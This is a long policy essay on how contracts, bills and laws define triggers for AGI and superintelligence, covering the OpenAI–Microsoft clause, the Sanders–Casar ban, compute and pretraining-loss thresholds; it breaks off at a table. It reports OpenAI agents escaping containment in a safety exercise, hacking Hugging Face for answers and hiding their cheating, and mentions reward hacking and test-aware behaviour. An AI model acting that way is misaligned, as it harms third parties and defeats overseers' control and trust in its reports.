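When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, collects the public statements about this clause in chronological order.

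At first the only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's description of its corporate structure left its board to decide when a system had met that definition. The aim was for a nonprofit, not a commercial partner, to control AGI for everyone's benefit.

If OpenAI's board had failed to recognise AGI, Microsoft would have retained rights to a system that the nonprofit meant to keep. If the board had declared AGI too early, Microsoft would have lost rights it had paid for. No individual person meets the charter's standard, so a strict board would probably have erred towards not declaring AGI. But OpenAI stood to gain from a lenient reading of "most", and its own board made the decision, so Microsoft had reason to worry about a premature declaration.

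The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly used a profit threshold instead. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The ability to generate $100 billion in profit is a bizarre definition of AGI, since hardly any human has ever generated that much. A narrow system that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might meet it. The definition might also exclude a system that could do every job, if ten competitors sold equally good ones and drove prices down. It makes more sense as a payment rule, because investors could expect their promised return before OpenAI took the technology back. The parties could still have argued over whether it was met, because the "ability to generate" a profit is a forecast.

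Under OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 terms, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so a failure to recognize AGI could not extend those rights indefinitely. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the companies did not publish the standard the panel would apply. In February 2026 they announced only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

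OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Both companies gained certainty. OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, but the payments now had an end date and a cap on their total. OpenAI could also now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but kept a non-exclusive one through 2032. It also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and no panel of experts could end the payments it received.

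A fixed date suits this contract because the parties mainly needed to know who would pay whom, and until when. It would work poorly for a safety duty because nobody knows when a dangerous system will appear.

OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI more freely once the trigger was gone. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra that September. Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

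### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, the day of Brockman's remark, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that could make such remarks expensive again. The stated aim, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar would ban the development and deployment of any AI system that meets either of two tests:

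- **Human performance:** it can "match or exceed" people at thinking across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or it "can easily be modified" to do so.
- **Disempowerment:** it is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

A person who tried to violate or get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to the ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

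Press accounts describe a higher bar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports for the Associated Press that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". The sponsors' summary is a better guide to their intent, though a court would apply only the words of the statute.

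The difference matters most for the meaning of "superintelligence." According to Roll Call, the word generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI, and AGI to AI that equals human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match" humans would therefore also ban AGI. For example, a program that thought exactly as well as an average office clerk would match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would be illegal as a superintelligence.

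A system that matches a given person one month will probably exceed them the next, so changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" would delay the ban only slightly. It matters much more which human the system has to match, and the summary doesn't specify that.

| Reading of "human" | What a system would have to do | Late-2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Do as well as an ordinary person on many kinds of mental task | Almost certainly qualify |
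| A trained worker in each field | Do a typical professional's work in many fields | Arguable: very strong in mathematics and hacking, less certain elsewhere |
| The best person in each field | Equal the best human work in many fields | Probably do not qualify yet |

The evidence is strong when models are compared with the median adult. GPT-6 Astra can beat the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, and leading models know far more science than an ordinary person. They still have weak spots, but "a broad range" does not mean every domain, so a gap in memory or spatial reasoning would not exclude them. Chen and colleagues, who credit current language models with general intelligence, would presumably have to say that companies are already selling superintelligence.

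Most AGI definitions set a high bar, so they tend to fail to trigger when they should. On its most natural reading, the human-performance test is one most people would pass, so it produces false alarms instead. If the sponsors wanted to ban only machines that outthink everyone, they would need the standard in the last row of the table, and the ban might then start very late.

The words "can easily be modified" widen the ban further. A developer could break the law by releasing a model that falls short of the definition if a customer could close the gap with a notebook, a search tool or a little extra training. This concern is sensible, because a change of set-up alone sharply raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But "easily" could mean an afternoon's work for a hobbyist or a month's work for a laboratory.

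### Danger and the pause on advanced AI

The disempowerment test comes much closer to the sponsors' stated fear. It doesn't compare systems with humans, and it would cover one that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but could not remember events from the previous week. Proving that a system meets the test would be hard, because an examiner can't let it try to disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to argue from tests of lesser abilities.

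One of the sponsors' examples might fall outside both tests. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This required skill at hacking and coordination, but not the ability to overthrow a government. Whether the agents also matched humans across a broad range of tasks depends on the same unanswered question of which humans to compare them with.

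Other parts of the proposal may cover such systems. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is especially broad, because a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and so does a chatbot that plays a suspect in police training. A drafter could exclude such programs by limiting the criterion to, for example, deceiving the system's own operators about safety tests.

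The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal department was running and had made rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems, and Cappelletti describes it as covering the most advanced ones. The summary gives no threshold for "advanced AI", such as a number of computing operations or a test score.

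That omission may matter more than the wording of the ban. Enforcers could argue for years about whether a system was a superintelligence, but the pause would apply from the start, so every laboratory would need to know immediately whether to stop work. "Most advanced" is also relative. If it means the best few existing models, some models will always qualify, regardless of capability. If it means anything better than today's models, developers need to know how much better, and at which tasks.

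The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Similar words with milder consequences

A year earlier, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. Its definition of superintelligence also includes systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify, and it also has the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance". But a system must have all three of these characteristics:

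1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human performance across "most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
3. It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

Sanders and Casar's human-performance test is close to the second characteristic alone, with "most" softened to "a broad range". These changes could matter a lot for GPT-5, which did very well in only three of the ten domains (mathematics, literacy and general knowledge) tested by Hendrycks and colleagues. That is not "most", but a prosecutor might call it a broad range. GPT-5's lack of long-term memory would also be a serious handicap in long autonomous work.

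Requiring all three characteristics makes the definition more likely to miss capable systems. An AI system that could run a company for a year would fall outside the definition if it had no way to modify itself. But the self-modification requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because the bill requires only that a system "potentially exhibit" this capacity. A capable coding agent with access to its own software might meet it.

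These uncertainties would do little harm, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the definition to tell officials what to look for, not to punish anyone for building a superintelligence. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. If the definition were too broad, their reports would include some unnecessary material.

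The bill's coercive parts depend instead on a compute threshold. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy such a system without doing so, and violators would pay at least $1,000,000 a day. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for the threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became another sponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

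Congress has passed one law that gives officials duties concerning AGI, and it doesn't define the term. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study adversaries' pursuit of it. The section does define "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

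An earlier bill for nearly the same committee did define AGI. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), a copy of the text that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems. The word "potential" makes the definition broad, since an unimpressive model might have the potential to match people after more training.

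| Text | Comparison with humans | What depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds bill | "Potential to match or exceed" across "most cognitive tasks" | What a Pentagon committee studies |
| Defence act, section 1535 | None | What a Pentagon committee studies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Match or exceed" across "most domains or tasks", plus autonomy and possible self-modification | What energy officials look out for |
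| Sanders–Casar summary | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Whether people go to prison |

The defence act could reasonably leave AGI undefined. The committee's duties began on a set date, so nobody had to establish that AGI existed or was near. Its remit also covers any system more advanced than existing ones, so its members can plan for a dangerous system without agreeing on whether it counts as AGI.

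The larger risk is that the committee does very little, which a precise definition of AGI would not have prevented. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. Its report is due on January 31, 2027.

The same act also shows that a trigger can be precise and still miss the systems that matter most. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess each "major" AI system, defined as one with at least 500 users a year. Anyone with access to the records can count users, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few. The definition also leaves out systems still in research or testing.

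### Super Intelligence as a name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump made "superintelligence" harder to use in any of these ways by signing an order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

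Trump explained that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". Giella (2026) writes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. She found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI". An official document about "super intelligence" might therefore concern a spam filter, a chatbot or a machine more intelligent than any human.

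A statute that defines the term is fairly safe from this, because courts apply the statute's definition however others use the term. Contracts, grants and rules that leave it undefined are at risk. Judges usually give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, and the federal government has just given this one a second meaning that covers far more systems.

### Vagueness in criminal law

Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance that they don't make up the rule themselves.

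In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers in one place paid different rates, and nobody could tell where a locality ended. The court held that a law is invalid if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". (So the vagueness test has a reference human too, and a fairly modest one.)

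*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a closer parallel to the Sanders–Casar human-performance test. A federal law lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court found that uncertainty about the estimate and the threshold together made the law too vague. Under the Sanders–Casar test, a jury would similarly have to choose a human, estimate how the machine compares, and decide how many domains make a broad range.

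The bill's supporters could reasonably reply that criminal law already includes many matters of degree, such as whether a driver was reckless. In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, which forbids "unreasonable" restraints of trade, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on judging such matters correctly. AI companies also have expert lawyers, and a new department could publish guidance. Courts are more forgiving of vagueness when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing or meant to do it. The word "attempts" in the summary suggests that the bill requires some intent.

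Juries have some experience of careful and reckless driving, but none of machines that match human cognition, and experts cannot agree whether today's models do. Intent doesn't help much either, because several companies openly aim to build AGI. If a system only has to "match" human cognition to count as AGI, their mission statements would be evidence of an attempt.

The comparison with nuclear weapons shows the same weakness. American law identifies the dangerous materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and a laboratory can test whether a sample contains them. A developer, however, might discover that a model matches human performance only after training it, when the offence of developing it would already be complete.

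A vague ban can also fail if courts uphold it but read it narrowly. If other methods of interpretation leave a criminal law seriously ambiguous, American courts read it in the defendant's favour. A developer on trial would argue that "human" means the best person in each field and that "a broad range" means nearly everything. If the judge agreed, a ban that seemed to wrongly cover today's chatbots would instead cover almost nothing, missing systems it was meant to cover.

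A vague definition of AGI causes fewer problems in a contract than in a statute. OpenAI and Microsoft could appoint a panel to decide what AGI meant, and they renegotiated when that no longer suited them. Someone charged under a statute doesn't have that option. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe and a company can often ask the regulator for guidance first. A law that fines companies for failing to report a model can therefore be less precise than one that imprisons people for building it.

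Lawmakers who want both a broad standard and prison sentences can separate the two. Under American drug law, officials apply general criteria, such as a drug's potential for abuse, to decide which substances go on a list, and dealers go to prison for selling what is on it. An AI law could likewise have a department apply the standard to a named system, publish its decision and hear appeals. Only a developer who carried on after that decision would face prison. Developers would have fair notice, but a company could finish training a dangerous system before the department decided.

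## Triggers based on training compute and training loss

A compute threshold can take effect before a developer finishes, or even starts, training a system. It also doesn't depend on how the system compares with humans, so policymakers don't have to choose which humans to use as the benchmark.

For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number of operations in advance with a simple product:

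Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses to process each token (a word or fragment of a word), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about 6ND operations. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

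An inspector can check the training compute figure against the hardware. If 50,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second run at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 10^26 operations. Purchases of chips and electricity also leave invoices, so a run of this size is hard to hide.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using compute as a first filter. They argued that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and wanted test results to help decide which safeguards a model needed. If such a filter misses a risky model, nobody examines that model at all, so a miss is worse than a false alarm.

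### Thresholds in four laws

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and applies it to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act with the amendments the state's governor negotiated.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
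| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous year, for the heaviest duties | All frontier developers: publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones: also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous year | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours (from January 1, 2027) |

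Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the other two state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53's revenue test spares universities and small companies from the law's heaviest duties, but it would also spare a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and hardly any sales, whatever its model could do.

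The laws also differ in which computation they count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Its definition doesn't mention the experiments a company runs to find a good training method, though these can use a lot of computation. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data.

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 has no comparable way to add a single dangerous model. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

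### A human upbringing in operations

A person would fall below all of these thresholds. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. At that rate, the first billion seconds of a person's life (about 32 years) would take 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American ones.

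That estimate is very rough. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put the total for the upbringing between 10^22 and 10^26 operations. The estimate also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

A compute threshold measures the scale of a training run, not intelligence, so it can exclude every human without being wrong or implying that people lack general intelligence. But the estimate does give drafters a reason to worry, because if people can become generally intelligent on about 10^24 operations, a machine might eventually do so too, and no compute trigger now in force would cover it.

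### The December 2026 disclosures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far that capable models can stay under the American thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many had used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

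Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. If so, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the models that most need attention, though not by much. Kaplan expects this to change. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press.

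Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer", but it has to publish a report only for each new model above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report, even if the model outperformed every larger rival.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 cutoff alone meant the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents wasn't covered, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California did say that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

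But "reporting threshold" could refer to harm as well as compute. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody might have gone unreported even if the model behind it had been trained with 10^27 operations. So McCandlish's explanation may be right, but a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

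His account of Anthropic's position is easier to confirm, since both Chinese reports give it. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible, though outsiders can't check the comparison while other laboratories keep their figures secret.

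California may move further away from limiting its AI rules by size. In November, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, a model that needs C₀ operations today will have an equal after t years that needs only

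C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when 6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.29 years (a little over 15 months).

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. On this estimate, by early 2027 a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that needed 10^26 when he signed it. Anthropic's proposed threshold would therefore roughly restore the law's original coverage, but 15 months later it would be as outdated as the current threshold.

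The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 44 months |
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |

The slowest rate comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. These multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

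However, these models were very small, trained with less than a millionth of the compute at which the laws apply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The small-model experiment also couldn't include methods that companies keep secret. A rate nearer six therefore seems more plausible for models close to a legal threshold, though it may overstate what a small group with few chips could do.

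A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to match. If it fell sixfold a year, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years, which a single chip working at 10^15 operations a second could reach in five months. The threshold would still correspond to the same level of ability, but inspectors would have to find training runs small enough to fit in an office. backslashN worries about international agreements for the same reason, since many proposals assume that governments can monitor every cluster of chips large enough to be dangerous.

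### Ability that the count misses

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer ability without repeating most of the computation. Suppose a large model that uses 100 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of examples. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^23 operations. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on all of those tokens takes another 6 × 10^22. Together, these steps take 2.6 × 10^23 operations, about a fortieth of the EU threshold, even if training the large model took 10^26.

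The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. But at $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the student in the example would cost about $360,000, including the cost of generating the teacher's text, which is well below that threshold. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher, but it might still be good enough at one dangerous task.

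Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, counts towards the training compute total in the EU and California. But one operation used this way may add much more ability than one used to train on text, and both count equally towards the total.

None of the compute thresholds in these laws counts the computation used to run a model after training. Raising the reasoning effort, for example, more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, with no further training. A developer, or a customer who can pay for more computation, can therefore raise a model's ability after the regulator has checked its training compute.

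This gap has probably widened. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving when they think for longer than in training from models that keep improving well beyond that point. He calls the second pattern "compute extrapolation" and believes laboratories began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. In one of his examples, a model uses 10^17 operations per task in training and 10^21 per task afterwards. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would take as much computation as a training run at the American threshold.

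Tillman expects the largest gains where a model can easily recognise partial progress, such as in mathematics and hacking. Hacking, one of the harms regulators most want to catch, may therefore also be among the least predictable from training compute.

### The earlier debate

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, that smaller models often outperformed larger ones, and that techniques applied after training could add a lot of ability. She expected the existing thresholds to fail, and preferred thresholds that were adjusted as the field changed and supplemented by other measures of risk.

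Later events have favoured Hooker's position on the number itself. A cutoff that a company can stay under while advancing the frontier is a poor filter for frontier models. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better. They wanted regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics, and never proposed that compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. Since a notification duty imposes little burden, one way to reduce misses is to set the number much lower and accept more false alarms. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, which would be a manageable number of notifications for a government office to read.

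A law that used Hooker's moving threshold to cover, for example, the largest tenth of each year's models would always cover some models, even if none were dangerous. It might also stop covering a dangerous model merely because larger ones had appeared.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that improves along with algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average penalty for bad predictions on text that it has not seen:

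Loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ)

N is now the number of tokens in the test text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

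Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. It fell from about 0.90 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If a better algorithm lets a developer match an older model's loss with a tenth of the compute, the new model may fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit would apply to both models equally.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that new transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

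Developers may soon reach that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, a developer at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. At the earlier rate, the same progress would have taken about one and a half to two and a half years.

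A single loss limit for all companies requires them to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. For example, if a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 if the word is one token and 0.6 if it is two. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but every company would also have to use the same test text.

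### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 机器之心 gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

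| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models each had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. These results are a serious objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions "other measurements".

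Kaplan's second worry is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They might change how they end the pretraining run, or train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, and then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by reporting a bad figure. But to get a bad score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

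He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models and heavier reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this incentive. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores improved with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

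Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. OpenAI worries that lower loss could instead make models more dangerous, because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks better pretraining would improve the monitors too.

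### What a loss limit would delay

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes that a limit on loss would be good but worse than other ways to slow AI development. It considers a simple version of the limit, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months.

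They agree with Kaplan that companies could game the measure, and give an extreme example. A very capable model could be built never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, which would make its loss infinite. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones, they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

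Larsen and colleagues worry less about differences between companies, since a third party could prepare a shared test, than about the stages after pretraining. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then most likely help build even more capable ones without crossing the limit.

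Larsen and colleagues also expect an "overhang" of better algorithms that researchers discover during the pause but companies have not yet used. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend, and someone might steal the discoveries before then. They still think the extra months would probably matter more than the faster progress afterwards, which would make the delay worthwhile. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Enforcing that would be much harder than counting chips, because a company can keep a new algorithm in a short file until the limit is lifted.

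## Triggers based on tasks and dangerous capabilities

Compute and loss are indirect measures of what a model can do, whereas a capability trigger relies on testing the model directly on tasks such as breaking into a network or running AI experiments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

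A capability trigger depends on a single task or role rather than the full set of mental abilities on an ability list, so a model that can't remember yesterday's conversation can still reach a hacking threshold. Most people may fall short of a hacking threshold, but as with a compute threshold, this doesn't imply that they lack general intelligence.

### The current thresholds

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, the version in force since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). A "zero-day exploit" is a working attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

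| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Human in the comparison | What it starts |
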